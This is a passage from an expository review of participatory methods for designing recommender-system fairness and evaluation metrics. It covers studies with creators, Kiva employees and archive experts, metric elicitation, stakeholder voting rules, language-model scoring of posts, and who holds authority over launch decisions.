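This comes to 3.2 points for groups of 20, so a fair system fails the test about 11% of the time. For groups of 200 it is one point, and a fair system almost never fails.

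| Creators per group | Fair system fails, two groups | Fair system fails, five groups | System with a true gap of 8 points passes, two groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 11% | 51% | 17% |
| 50 | 1% | 9% | 7% |
| 200 | Under 0.001% | Under 0.001% | 0.1% |

The creator wanted to compare all demographic groups, but doing so makes the problem worse because each extra group is another chance for an unusually high or low average. With five groups of 20, a fair system fails about half the time.

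A statistician would add a margin of error to the measured gap. For two groups of 20 creators, the margin is about 6 points either way, so even a measured gap of zero would not establish that the true gap is below the five-point tolerance. With 200 creators per group, the margin shrinks to 2 points and the rule becomes usable.

A statistician would also check how exposure varies within each group. Suppose every creator in one group of 20 reaches 10% of their followers, while in the other group 19 creators reach 5% and one reaches 100%. The averages are 10% and 9.75%, so the system passes easily, although nearly everyone in the second group gets half as much exposure as creators in the first.

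These repairs don't replace the creator's contribution, because statistics can't establish that demographic groups are the right comparison or that a gap of five points is tolerable but a gap of ten is not. Some questions need both creators' judgment and statistical knowledge. Two other creators thought exposure should depend on the quality of the content, which the 5% rule ignores. To adjust for quality, a platform would need a measure that doesn't rely on views, since views partly result from the exposure being examined. Smith and colleagues note that measuring quality accurately is still an open problem.

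The platform would also have to know each creator's race, gender identity or other characteristics, which creators may not want to share. Twelve of the 13 participants described themselves as White, some along with another identity, so the focus groups included few of the people a comparison by race is meant to protect.

### Employees of a microlender

Kiva is a US nonprofit whose website lets people lend small sums, usually $25, to borrowers around the world. Its recommender affects which borrowers the lenders see. For *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems* (2026), Robledo Yamamoto, Mattei and colleagues ran three workshops with nine Kiva employees from five departments. Each workshop had two to four participants and two one-hour sessions.

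These employees included experts who worked directly on system design and engineering. Others designed the pages that lenders see or worked with the local organisations that support borrowers. No lenders or borrowers took part. The researchers had no access to lenders' details for privacy reasons, and involving borrowers from dozens of countries would have raised practical, language and ethical problems, so the employees had to speak for both groups.

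The participants considered two situations: search results for a new lender, and personalised emails to someone who had lent before. They listed everything that might affect fairness, chose the three most important factors and discussed what each would mean for lenders, borrowers and partner organisations.

One employee suggested treating loans like stalls at a farmers' market, where sellers take turns in the best places. The employee reached this idea without any mathematics, and it is close to the system by Biega and colleagues that shares out attention over a series of rankings. The employee also noted that loans differ in size, so giving each one the same number of days in a good position may not be fair to borrowers who need more money.

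Participants in each workshop also had to name three key indicators of fairness. The most popular choices were the rate at which lenders become repeat users, which Kiva calls conversion, and the funding rate of loans that are about to expire or almost fully funded. One employee defended conversion as good for borrowers, because lenders who return will fund more loans. But Kiva could probably raise conversion by giving the best positions to borrowers with appealing photographs, and the same employee thought it unfair that a clear picture of a smiling face attracts lenders. Conversion is also a growth metric that almost any company would track, so using it to measure fairness requires a second metric that shows which borrowers benefit.

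The groups could agree on three indicators but not on how to combine them into one judgment. The indicators affect each other, and nobody could predict how improving one would change the others. Suppose a new email raises conversion from 10% to 11% but lowers the funding rate of expiring loans from 80% to 78%. The change is an improvement only if one point of conversion is worth more than two points of the funding rate. One employee proposed starting with a weight for each factor, measuring the results and then adjusting. This could show how the indicators move together, but Kiva would still have to decide how much each one matters.

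This difficulty extends beyond Kiva. Burke and colleagues point out that any evaluation covering several stakeholders may need a strategy for reaching an overall verdict, since each group can have quite different metrics. The Kiva researchers were less concerned with a verdict than with finding indicators that employees from different departments could all understand and argue about, even if they never fully agreed.

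Many of the indicators in their final list are things to record rather than finished metrics. "Borrower characteristics, such as age" becomes a metric only when someone adds an outcome and a comparison, such as the share of loans funded for older and younger borrowers. Kiva could almost immediately calculate another indicator, the percentage of users who search instead of relying on recommendations, but a rise could mean either that lenders feel more in control or that the recommendations have got worse.

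### Experts on medieval charters

*A Multistakeholder Approach to Value-Driven Co-Design of Recommender System Evaluation Metrics* (Atzenhofer-Baumgartner, Vogeler and Kowald, 2025) describes workshops about Monasterium.net, an online archive of more than 685,000 medieval charters, which are documents recording things like grants of land. The 25 participants, drawn from more than 70 candidates, formed five groups of five, one for each stakeholder position that Burke and colleagues describe. They included archivists, digitisation specialists, researchers and publishers. Each group met for an hour in March 2025.

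The study lists the lack of non-expert users as a limitation, but it uses "non-expert" for people who aren't specialists in the subject. An archivist who knows nothing about recommenders would therefore count as an expert, although they are a non-expert in the sense that matters for designing metrics. Some participants were experts in both senses, because the group that ran the platform included developers. Participants had varying experience of recommenders and received background material beforehand.

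These participants did less of the metric design than the creators and dating-app users did. They discussed mock-ups of different recommendation methods and responded to provocative statements, such as that a relevant recommendation needs no explanation. The researchers then identified common themes in the transcripts and turned them into eight "metric directions", which describe things to measure but don't include formulas.

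Participants from several groups firmly rejected popularity as a reason to recommend a charter. One publisher or editor asked, "Why do I care if the charter is trending or not?" Another member of that group thought a document nobody had looked at for 150 years might be especially interesting. An engineer using a standard method from online shopping could easily have missed this, since popular items tend to do well in offline tests.

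The direction closest to a usable metric is "collection representation", which compares recommendations with the contents of the archive. If a monastery holds 10% of the charters but receives 4% of the recommendations, it gets 40% of its proportional share. But proportional shares may be the wrong target. One participant warned that recommendations could perpetuate the interests of 19th- and early 20th-century scholars. If those interests also influenced which charters were available online, a recommender that matched the collection would preserve the bias. Historians would have to help choose a better target.

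Another direction, "research integration", would track whether recommended charters later appear in publications, teaching materials or curated collections. Such use is much closer to what scholars value than clicks are, but it could take years to appear. The measure would also need a comparison group, because a historian might have found the same charter without the recommender.

In a follow-up, *What Do Humanities Scholars Need?*, Atzenhofer-Baumgartner and Kowald (2026) analysed the remarks of 18 of the 25 participants who were actively doing research. Some wanted documents that challenged their current line of argument as well as ones that supported it. One compared this to a tool that offers both synonyms and antonyms. This wish affects the choice of test as well as the choice of recommender, because an ordinary offline test rewards a system for finding what the scholar has already used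 and could penalise it for such suggestions.

### What participants doubted

Participants in the provider study raised serious objections to their own metrics. Two dating-app users found it hard to decide where to set the limit between fair and unfair, and one asked about "the kind of arbitrary numbers that we're choosing". A design team could make the choice less arbitrary by comparing outcomes on either side of the limit, such as how many views a creator loses when the gap is five points instead of ten.

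Other objections concerned conflicts between participants. An illustrator wanted Instagram to ban AI-generated art, which they considered theft from artists. Another member of the group made art with AI and thought a ban or a lower ranking would be unfair. An exposure metric can't settle this dispute because it only divides exposure among posts already eligible for recommendation. Equal exposure for both kinds of art would satisfy the person who made art with AI but not the illustrator, who thought AI-generated art should not be eligible at all.

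Several of the dating-app users wanted apps to show people a wider range of profiles, partly to reduce discrimination. But one pointed out that trans people sometimes match with people who are hostile to them, so wider exposure can put them at risk. The participants agreed that some trade-off between variety and safety was unavoidable, but did not know how to resolve it.

Some participants also worried about what companies would do once they had a metric. One feared that developers would stop caring about people's experiences as long as the number stayed within its limit. Another saw that a platform could meet a fairness target by driving away the people the target was supposed to protect. Suppose an app has 100 trans users. Forty reach 50% of their intended audience, the same share as other users, and 60 reach only 20%. The group's average is 32%, which is 18 points too low. If those 60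 people delete their accounts, the gap disappears even though the app has not improved. The participant had recognised, without using statistical terms, that a metric calculated only on current users can improve because people leave. Counting how many members of each group leave would reveal the problem.

One dating-app user doubted that anyone could measure fairness and called it "an impossible task". Kiva's employees had similar doubts. One was unsure whether it would be fair for all loans posted on the same day to be funded at the same speed. Another recalled that some lenders had lost money without understanding the risk and asked whether that was a fairness problem or only felt like one.

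These doubts are a good reason not to treat one number as proof that a system is fair, but a weaker reason to avoid measurement altogether. If creators from one group consistently reach far fewer of their followers than other creators do, and the groups are large enough to rule out chance, a platform has something to investigate even if nobody can define fairness completely.

### Whether anyone has used the metrics

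None of the three teams reports calculating any of these metrics on live data, showing the participants a finished formula, or using one of the metrics in a launch decision. The studies are therefore evidence that people can propose metrics, but not that the metrics work.

Ekstrand and colleagues describe the provider study as doing more than its own paper reports. They recommend that designers turn people's ideas into mathematics and then discuss the formulas with them, because the formulas can miss something obvious to the participants. They cite the provider study as an example of this two-step process and write that it involved recommender practitioners. But the study's paper describes a single session per group, with providers as the only participants and no discussion of designers' formulas.

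Smith returned to the study in a 2025 dissertation and added some cautions. People who volunteer for such research may care more about fairness than most, and their idea of it may partly reflect their own interests. Their stated preferences may also differ from their behavior. Smith still argues that imperfect involvement may be better than none. This later account of the study adds no test of the metrics on a platform's data.

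The Kiva team shared its findings with the organisation and plans to build a dashboard of the indicators for employees. The dashboard would be the first chance to see whether the indicators change any decisions. The charter archive had no recommender in use when the follow-up appeared in April 2026, so the researchers had no live recommendations to measure. They could still test the collection representation metric on simulated lists, since it needs only the recommended charters and the archives they came from.

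Project HERMES, a Slovak research project on recommenders that serve several groups, took its workshop results back to participants, but the results were not metrics. The workshops, held with an online retailer, lasted three hours each and included business staff, outside stakeholders and technical staff. Participants had rated 31 values beforehand, and the researchers worked from values to norms, then to design requirements and finally to technical solutions. According to KInIT's *Project HERMES*, a summary by the institute that ran the project, developers favoured values they could implement technically, such as accuracy and explainability, while outside stakeholders cared more about well-being and effects on society. If developers alone turn values into metrics, they may drop the values that are hardest to measure first.

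The project's main product is a checklist of 23 features, such as an incognito mode and the option to turn off personalisation. *D2.1 Validated self-assessment and checklist for Trustworthy RS* (Kompan, 2026) reports that all the stakeholders validated the checklist during the workshops, but does not explain what they had to check or what would have made an item fail. Most of the items ask whether a feature exists, which a non-expert can often find out by using the site. Others need measurement, such as the item that requires the "desired values of novelty and serendipity". Kompan assessed two websites, Booking.com and the Slovak bookseller Martinus.sk, and gave both a "yes" on this item without any figures.

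Another item is whether the platform collects statistics that would reveal if a stakeholder is at a disadvantage, and whether it has ways to prevent this. This item is the most similar to the fairness metrics from the other workshops. The answer for both websites is "N/A". Kompan explains that some items require detailed knowledge of a platform or its algorithm that is not public.

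## Methods that derive an objective from people's judgments

Kiva's employees could name indicators of fairness but couldn't say how much each should count, and two dating-app users struggled to set a cutoff between fair and unfair. Several research teams have tried to spare people these numerical choices. They ask people for ordinary judgments, such as which of two outcomes is better, and use software to work out a formula that fits those judgments.

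| Method | What people supply | What the software computes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metric elicitation | Choices between two sets of results | The weights that explain the choices | One person's metric |
| One model per stakeholder | Choices between individual cases | A scoring formula for each person, then a vote | A ranking for each new case |
| Social-choice recommender | Several definitions of fairness | Which definitions should influence this list, then a vote | A reordered list for each user |
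| Written criteria | A description of good or bad content | A language model's score for each post | A number that developers can use in ranking |

### Finding a weight by halving

*Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons* (Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues, 2018) begins with a doctor choosing between programs that diagnose cancer. She may know which of two programs she prefers but be unable to quantify the harm of a missed cancer or a false alarm. In metric elicitation, she compares pairs of results, and an algorithm searches for the weights that would explain her choices.

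A music service could use the same idea to balance user benefit against provider exposure. Suppose it measures both from 0 to 100, and one person's judgments follow this formula, although she couldn't say what her own w is:

score = w × user benefit + (1 − w) × provider exposure

The program offers her two changes to the current system. Change A raises user benefit by b points, and change B raises provider exposure by e points. She prefers A if w × b is larger than (1 − w) × e, that is, if w is larger than e / (b + e). The program can choose b and e to test any value of w. It tests the middle of the range first, and each answer rules out half of the remaining values. The table shows this process for someone whose w is 0.70.

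| Question | A: user benefit | B: provider exposure | Value tested | Choice | Remaining range for w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +10 | +10 | 0.500 | A | 0.500 to 1 |
| 2 | +5 | +15 | 0.750 | B | 0.500 to 0.750 |
| 3 | +7.5 | +12.5 | 0.625 | A | 0.625 to 0.750 |
| 4 | +6.25 | +13.75 | 0.688 | A | 0.688 to 0.750 |
| 5 | +5.63 | +14.38 | 0.719 | B | 0.688 to 0.719 |
| 6 | +5.94 | +14.06 | 0.703 | B | 0.688 to 0.703 |
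| 7 | +6.09 | +13.91 | 0.695 | A | 0.695 to 0.703 |

Seven consistent answers narrow the weight to a range 1/128 wide, which is less than 0.01. The procedure that Hiranandani and colleagues designed needs four comparisons for each halving, or 28 for the same precision, because it covers a wider family of metrics and shows only results that a real classifier could achieve. They prove that the number of comparisons grows very slowly as the required precision increases, and that no method can make it grow more slowly.

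Their experiments used simulated answers. Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice*, ran the first test with people. Ten participants, half of whom knew nothing about machine learning, compared cancer classifiers with results shown as counts out of 100 patients. All ten could say which kind of error was worse, but none was fully confident about how much worse. They agreed that comparing two classifiers was easier than naming a number.

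The weights inferred from their choices implied that a missed cancer was between 1.8 and 31 times as bad as a false alarm. The higher figure is very imprecise. The search stopped once it had narrowed the weight to a range about 0.03 wide, and because a small error in a weight near 0 or 1 causes a large error in the ratio, the true ratio could be anywhere from 20 to 63.

Each person then made 15 further choices, and the inferred metrics predicted between 73% and 100% of them, with an average of 91%. Ali and colleagues had no other method to compare this with. Some of the random pairs may have been easy to predict, since almost any sensible weights would favour a classifier that missed far fewer cancers.

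### Inconsistent answers and extra weights

Halving never returns to a range it has ruled out. If the person in the table picks B by mistake at question 1, the program searches only below 0.5, and its estimate ends just under 0.5 even if she answers every later question correctly. A mistake at question 7 moves the estimate by less than 0.01.

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, measured how often people contradict themselves. In two studies with 112 people, participants chose which of two fictional patients should receive a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Some pairs were repeated with the layout changed. In the second study, participants departed from their usual answer at most 1% of the time on pairs where nearly everybody agreed. On controversial pairs, participants in the two studies did so about 10–18% of the time. Misclicks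 are probably not the main cause, because participants in the second study could correct a choice and did so in under 2% of trials.

People's answers were less stable for comparisons they found difficult, and the questions get harder as halving proceeds. In the table, the better option scores 4 points higher at question 1 and less than 0.1 points higher at question 7. Hiranandani and colleagues' proof allows for wrong answers only when two options are nearly equal in value. These errors tend to come late and do little damage. The proof doesn't cover someone who changes her mind about an early question because her mood has changed.

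Suppose each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong. Then the chance that all seven are right is only 48%. Asking every question three times and taking the majority answer raises this to 82% but requires 21 answers, and asking five times raises it to 94% but requires 35. These figures hold only if the mistakes are independent, and a person who remembers her first answer may repeat it.

The number of questions grows with the number of measures. With four measures, the program can find the three ratios by comparing each measure with the same reference, which takes 21 consistent answers. A value model with 13 terms would take 84. Asking each question five times would raise that to 420, and with a 10% error rate, the chance that all 12 searches go right would still be only about 49%. Most people would give up long before answering 420 questions. Developers could reduce the number of terms by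 grouping similar actions, but somebody would have to decide which actions are similar.

The number of comparisons needed grows this slowly only because the formula is a weighted sum. If someone cares more about exposure once listeners are well served, no single set of weights will fit her answers. The comparisons also can't reveal that she cares about something the service doesn't measure, no matter how many she makes.

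The recovered weights can also be misleading. In one of Hiranandani's simulated tests, the metric was one weighted sum divided by another. The true weights in the numerator were 0.8 and 0.2, but the procedure returned 0.23 and 0.77. The two formulas still gave roughly proportional scores because the weights in the denominator had changed too. A team checking an inferred metric would learn more from how it ranks systems than from its weights.

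### One model for each stakeholder of a food charity

Comparing two whole systems still requires people to interpret summary numbers. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) asked people about single cases instead. They worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh nonprofit whose volunteers drive surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations such as food pantries. Employees decided who got each donation, and 20% of the recipient organisations were getting 70% of the donations. Sending more food to poorer areas might mean longer drives, so the charity wanted its stakeholders to help decide how to balance the two.

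The researchers built 23 models with the charity's employees, volunteers, donors and recipient organisations. None of the participants had a programming background. In a one-hour session, each answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two imaginary organisations should get a donation. Eight factors described the choice, including travel time, the poverty rate in the area and the number of weeks since the last donation. Software then found a weight for each factor that fitted the person's answers.

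Fifteen people also wrote their own scoring rules by hand and chose whether those rules or the learned model represented them better. Ten chose the learned model and five chose their own rules. For the 14 people who also answered 50 new comparisons, the learned models predicted 83% of answers on average and the handwritten rules 78%. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) had reported roughly 90% for an earlier stage of the project. For these 14 people, the learned models' accuracy ranged from 94% down to 56%, which is barely better than chance. The volunteer with the 56% model had written rules that predicted 80%.

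The director of a shelter and food pantry preferred his own rules to a learned model, even though the rules predicted 76% of his answers and the model predicted 90%. He thought a policy should follow from principles, not from a collection of individual decisions. The comparisons made one of the charity's employees think about daily operations and travel time, while writing rules made her think about poverty and income. The two methods drew different priorities from the same person, so we can't assume that either one simply uncovered what she already believed.

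Two of the eight factors were the time since an organisation's last donation and its total donations over three months. Nobody can see an unequal distribution in a single decision, but showing this history beside each case lets a person favour whoever has been left out without looking at any statistics. A music service could do the same by showing reviewers how much exposure each artist has had this month.

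For each donation, every model ranks all the eligible organisations, and the software combines the rankings with the Borda rule. If there are 100 organisations, a first place earns 99 points, a second place 98 and a last place none. Participants gave employees 46% of the votes on average, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. Because there were three employees and six donors, each employee's model counted more than eight times as much as each donor's.

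Lee and colleagues replayed 1,760 past donations to compare the results with employees' decisions. The Gini index in the table is 0 when every organisation gets the same number of donations and 100 when one gets them all.

| | Employees' decisions | Stakeholders' algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index | 68 | 42 |
| Share going to the half that received least | About 5% | About 20% |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
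| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

Choosing recipients at random gave a Gini index of 32, so a more equal distribution alone is weak evidence that the stakeholders' judgment was good. The algorithm's results are more impressive taken together, because it also sent food to poorer areas over slightly shorter distances. But a replay can't show whether those organisations would have accepted the food or whether volunteers would have signed up for the trips. The finished tool recommends 12 organisations, but an employee makes the decision and may choose differently.

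The people who eat the food took no part because the charity had no contact details for them, so staff of the recipient organisations spoke on their behalf. *WeBuildAI* reports that participants generally trusted the result more for having helped to build it, but one volunteer trusted the charity less after seeing how little weight its employees gave to poverty, income and access to food.

### Several fairness definitions for one list

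The food charity's models all scored the same eight factors, but a recommender may have to serve groups that define fairness differently, and it also has to fit each user's taste. *Dynamic Fairness-aware Recommendation Through Multi-agent Social Choice* (Aird, Farastu and colleagues, including Burke and Mattei, 2023) proposes a design for this, drawing on interviews at Kiva. Each fairness concern gets its own small program, called a fairness agent. It contains a metric for how fair recent recommendation lists have been, a measure of how well the concern suits a given user, and a way of ranking items.

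When a user arrives, the system decides which agents will influence the list, then combines their rankings with an ordinary recommender's ranking. Because both steps happen after the ordinary recommender has produced its ranking, developers can add or change a definition of fairness without retraining the recommender.

In Aird, Štefancová and colleagues (2024), *Social Choice for Heterogeneous Fairness in Recommendation*, three agents with different metrics share a microlending site. One aims to put a loan of more than $5,000 near the top of people's lists. Another compares the exposure of loans from countries with low funding rates with that of other loans, counting high positions for more. The third wants 20% of recommendations to come from poorly funded sectors. One way of choosing between them is a lottery:

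chance of selection ∝ (1 − fairness so far) × (match with the user)²

The table applies this to one lender, with made-up numbers.

| Concern | Fairness so far | Match with this lender | Product | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large loans | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.020 | 11% |
| Poorly funded countries | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.100 | 54% |
| Poorly funded sectors | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.064 | 35% |

Large loans are furthest behind, but this lender seldom funds one, so the system will usually wait for a more suitable lender. A simpler rule that always picked the concern furthest behind produced very fair lists in the experiment but lost a lot of accuracy. Picking one agent by lottery worked about as well as combining all of them with weights, and it needs less computation.

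These results come from offline tests that measure accuracy with nDCG, so the earlier doubts about such tests apply here too. Aird and colleagues call their choice of fairness metrics "somewhat arbitrary" and say they had not yet consulted stakeholders fully. The design can combine the definitions that a workshop produces, but it provides no way to check whether they are good. Developers set the targets and decided how much weight to give the ordinary recommender relative to the agents.

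### How the voting rule changes the outcome

The food charity and the microlending system both end in a vote, and different ways of counting votes can produce different winners from the same preferences. Suppose seven people must choose among three music feeds, and we could measure how much each person would benefit from each feed.

| | Hits first | Mixed | New artists first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of four listeners | 2 | 1 | 0 |
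| Each of two established songwriters | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| One new songwriter | 0 | 1 | 10 |

- **Head-to-head majority:** "Hits first" wins, because it beats each of the others by four votes to three.
- **Borda rule:** "Mixed" wins with 9 points, ahead of "Hits first" with 8 and "New artists first" with 4.
- **Highest total benefit:** "New artists first" wins with 12, ahead of "Mixed" with 9 and "Hits first" with 8.
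- **Best result for the worst-off person:** "Mixed" wins, because it is the only feed that gives everybody something.

More data about the seven people would not settle which rule is right. The rules differ on whether a large benefit to one person can outweigh small benefits to four, and on how much a second choice should count. Non-experts can discuss these questions without training. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People (2026)* treats stakeholders as voters and a system's possible outputs as candidates, but it does not count the company as a voter, because the company decides how the votes produce an output.

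The difference also appears in real data. In the 2024 microlending experiment, the Borda rule improved fairness least but preserved accuracy somewhat better than Copeland's rule, which counts head-to-head wins. A third method, rescoring, adds a fixed bonus to the predicted score of each item that an agent wants to promote. It beat both rules, raising the combined fairness measure above 0.9 out of 1 without a noticeable loss of accuracy. One likely reason is that rescoring uses the size of the gaps between items' scores, which a ranking discards. The researchers had already found a good size for the bonus in earlier work, so the comparison may favor rescoring.

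Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, looked at who loses under each rule. They estimated people's preferences from four sets of real choices, including the food charity's. In one set, 2,387 people had compared responses from language models. Three rules each left some of these people worse off than if a coin had decided between the responses: maximising total benefit, deciding as a randomly chosen person would, and pooling everybody's answers, which is the usual way to train a chatbot on human feedback.

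As a remedy, they test a floor, a minimum benefit that each person must receive while the system maximises the total. Raising the floor lowered the average benefit, mostly because of a few people whose wishes could be met only by reducing everybody else's benefit. The choice of rule matters most when people want opposite things. At the food charity, people differed mainly in how strongly they felt, not in what they wanted, so letting a randomly chosen person decide reduced the total only to a limited extent.

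Pooling can give some people more influence than others without anyone choosing to do so. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, pooling has the same effect on average as settling each question the way a randomly drawn respondent would. Someone who answers 500 questions therefore has more influence than someone who answers 50. Adding up benefits also has a hidden bias, because models of this type infer the strength of a preference partly from consistency. A person who wavers over hard cases can appear to care less than one who answers quickly by a fixed rule.

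People may also misstate their preferences to get their way. In the music example, two listeners could make "Hits first" win under the Borda rule, by 8 points to 7, by moving "Mixed" from second place to last. If the option with the highest total benefit wins, one listener could make "Hits first" win by claiming a benefit of 50 from it, which raises its total to 56. Drawing one person at random and following her choice removes the incentive to lie, but it can do great harm when a small group cares intensely about something that the majority mildly opposes. Lee and colleagues consider manipulation very unlikely in their system because one model votes on many unpredictable donations, though they say this still needs testing in practice. A record label with thousands of songs and a stake in every list would have more reason to attempt manipulation.

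### Criteria in plain language

People can also describe in writing what they want more or less of, instead of comparing outcomes, and a language model scores each post against the description. *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (2023) set out an early version of this method. The researchers started with a social science codebook for anti-democratic attitudes, which is the set of written instructions that human raters follow when they label posts. They turned the codebook into prompts for GPT-4, which rated posts on eight such attitudes without labelled examples to learn from. A feed can use those ratings as part of its objective. Piccardi and colleagues used a language model in a similar way in their experiment on X.

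The criteria in these systems came from researchers, but a group of users could write their own, such as "prefer posts that explain why someone holds a view". Anyone can read and debate this criterion, which is much harder to do with a numerical weight such as −43.2. The criterion also describes a quality that click and reply counts don't measure directly.

To use the scores, the feed still needs numerical thresholds and weights. Piccardi's threshold classifies a post as hostile if it has at least four of eight features. This treats all eight as equally serious, so a post with three of them in an extreme form passes. Someone also has to decide how far a good explanation should move a post in the ranking if few people are likely to enjoy it. Metric elicitation could help set that weight, since people could compare two versions of a feed without naming a number.

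It is harder to find out whether the scores measure what the words describe. Suppose 100 of 1,000 posts are hostile, and a language model correctly classifies 90% of each group. It flags 90 hostile posts and 90 harmless ones, so half of the posts it pushes down are harmless. It agrees with human raters on 90% of posts, but so would a program that never flagged anything, so reviewers need to know separately how many hostile posts the model misses and how many harmless ones it flags.

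They also need enough examples. A random sample of 100 posts would contain about ten hostile ones. If the model catches nine of them, its true success rate could plausibly be from 56% to nearly 100%. If it catches 90 of 100 hostile posts in a sample of 1,000, the range narrows to between 82% and 95%. The model could still have a much higher error rate for one dialect or one side of politics, so the team would have to check those groups separately, with enough posts from each.

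The wording of a criterion needs its own test because a language model could treat sarcasm differently under "insults opponents" than under "is disrespectful towards opponents", even if the two phrases seem interchangeable to the person writing the criterion. If the change in wording altered the scores of 5% of the roughly 1,700 posts that X gathers for one visit, it would affect about 85 posts, several times as many as a viewer may read. A team can score the same posts with several versions that its members consider equivalent and look at the posts whose classification changes. It should repeat the test whenever the company replaces the language model, because the same words may then produce different scores.

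Plain language therefore makes it much easier to say what a feed should reward, but moves most of the statistical difficulty into checking the scorer. This is still some progress for non-experts, because they can label posts and explain why the model was wrong about a flagged post, which they can't do with an error in one of 13 weights. A statistician would still have to draw the sample and work out the error rates.

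Raters may disagree about the labels. If three of five raters call a joke insulting and two find it harmless, those two will consider a scorer that follows the majority wrong every time such a joke appears. When the two are the people the joke is about, or people who tell such jokes to each other, the majority may be the wrong standard.

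## Who decides whether a metric is valid and a system is released

When raters disagree about whether a joke is insulting, someone still has to decide whether the model that scores jokes is good enough to use. People who help design a metric may have no say in this kind of decision. Suppose songwriters help a streaming service design an exposure metric, and everyone agrees that groups of artists should be within five points of each other. A test of the new recommender then finds a gap of 12 points, but the company releases the system anyway because listening time is up.

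Co-production is the highest of the four levels of participation that Ekstrand and colleagues describe. A project qualifies if users and other stakeholders have as much authority as the designers to decide whether the evaluation shows that the system is fit for purpose and ready for release. That has to include authority over the metric, because a company that can redefine "exposure" after seeing the results could, for example, reduce a reported gap from 12 points to four.

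The paper doesn't explain how an equal say would work. If each side had a veto, the songwriters could stop a new recommender they considered unfair, but they couldn't remove an existing one, because the company could veto the change. They would also need the right to demand a review of the system already in use. Ekstrand and colleagues do want affected people to take part in regular reviews after launch, including decisions to remove features.

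### Surveys, forums and community-run feeds

The table applies the test to several existing practices.

| Practice | What affected people decide | Who has the last word |
|---|---|---|
| Surveys and A/B tests | Their own answers and clicks | The company |
| Meta's Community Forums | What to recommend on a topic that Meta chose | Meta |
| Kiva's workshops | Nothing directly, since employees spoke for lenders and borrowers | Kiva |
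| The food charity's voting system | Their own scoring models and how to divide the votes | An employee, for each donation |
| A public broadcaster's recommender | Usually nothing directly | The broadcaster |
| A custom feed on Bluesky | Whatever the feed's owner lets them decide | The feed's owner |

Meta's forums are the largest of these consultations. According to Meta, participants read background material, discuss it in groups of eight to ten, question a panel of experts and answer the same survey before and after. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which runs the forums with Meta, counted more than 6,300 participants from 32 countries in the forum on bullying in virtual worlds. The most recent, in November 2025, asked 503 people in India and the United States about AI agents.

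BIT, a consultancy that worked on the pilot, describes the forums in *Who should make decisions regarding governance of a social media platform* as an effort to "decentralise decision-making". Meta says more modestly that the findings "inform" its decisions. It credits the forum on bullying with a direct role in its decision to add a tool that detects speech in public virtual worlds and can mute it. But Meta made that decision, and it also picks the topics. One of its criteria is that a topic should affect a whole category of governance and not just one product, which seems to rule out the launch of a particular ranking change.

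The forum most relevant to ranking was a 2022 pilot on misleading climate posts, with 257 people in five countries. BIT reports that one option was for Meta to reduce the spread of such posts, for example by ranking them lower. Participants preferred informing and educating users. Even if they had chosen lower ranking, Meta would still have had to decide how to identify a misleading post and how far to move it down.

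Public broadcasters have a remit to inform and educate, and many get little or no money from advertising, so they have less reason to maximize viewing time. But the remit is very general, so staff still have to turn "inform the public" into a metric, and the audience has no say in whether that metric is a good one.

Bluesky's open feeds allow something closer to co-production. A community can choose an objective for its feed, test it and withdraw it without asking the company. Whether this counts as co-production depends on how the community makes decisions. If one programmer runs a feed for 50,000 people, they have no more authority over it than X's users have over theirs, though they can switch feeds without losing their account or contacts. Ekstrand and colleagues see a clear case of co-production in projects that start within a community, such as a recommender that an artists' collective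 wants in order to help clients find its work.

### How far participatory projects go

In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023) reviewed 80 research papers on AI projects that used participatory methods and interviewed 12 people who had worked on such projects. In most of the projects, researchers consulted people about particular details but made the main decisions themselves.

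| What the project did | Projects out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Let stakeholders shape the user interface | 80 |
| Had its leaders choose the participants | 74 |
| Met the same participants more than once | 18 |
| Let them give input on the model, its features, the objective or loss function, or decision thresholds | 8 |
| Kept community members involved throughout | 3 |
| Let them rule out AI as a solution | 0 |

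The fourth row is the most relevant to metrics, but it counts projects where participants gave input, whether or not they had authority to decide. The review includes only self-described participatory projects, so the share among all AI projects is almost certainly lower. It covers published research up to 2023, mostly from computing conferences, and may have missed work by charities and community groups.

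The last row partly reflects how Delgado and colleagues selected papers, since a project that had rejected AI would not have become a paper about designing an AI system. Still, the row contrasts sharply with the process Ekstrand and colleagues propose, which starts by asking affected people what they need, without assuming they need a recommender.

### Objections to sharing authority

A company that earns its money from advertising has a reason not to let users block a profitable launch. Ekstrand and colleagues call the tension between profit and social good "inherent" and don't claim to have resolved it. One of Delgado's interviewees said that performance targets come from the top of the organisation, and another felt "a little jaded" about whether companies would change course because of what participants wanted. A company could commit itself by making the participants' metric a guardrail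 in a launch rule like Spotify's and letting the participants set the margin. Under such a rule, the songwriters' five-point limit would have stopped the release. But the company can drop the rule when it becomes expensive, unless a contract or a law prevents this.

Participants may also be unrepresentative. One interviewee's advice on recruitment was to "just talk to some of your friends", and some projects used stand-ins, such as teachers in place of children. Meta avoids this in its forums by recruiting representative samples and helping people with internet access and childcare. But a representative sample of 500 people would include only about five from a group that makes up 1% of users, even if that group suffers most of the harm. Ekstrand and colleagues suggest asking the first participants who is missing. This helps find overlooked groups, but it makes the panel less like the general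 population, so its votes no longer reflect what most users want.

Even a well-chosen panel will include people with incompatible goals. Ekstrand and colleagues point to a method for ranking goals in a hierarchy, provided that the participants create it themselves. This works when people agree on the larger goal but differ about how to reach it. It can't settle a dispute between an illustrator who wants AI-generated art removed and an artist who makes it. If they put the question to a vote, they would only end up arguing about which voting rule to use.

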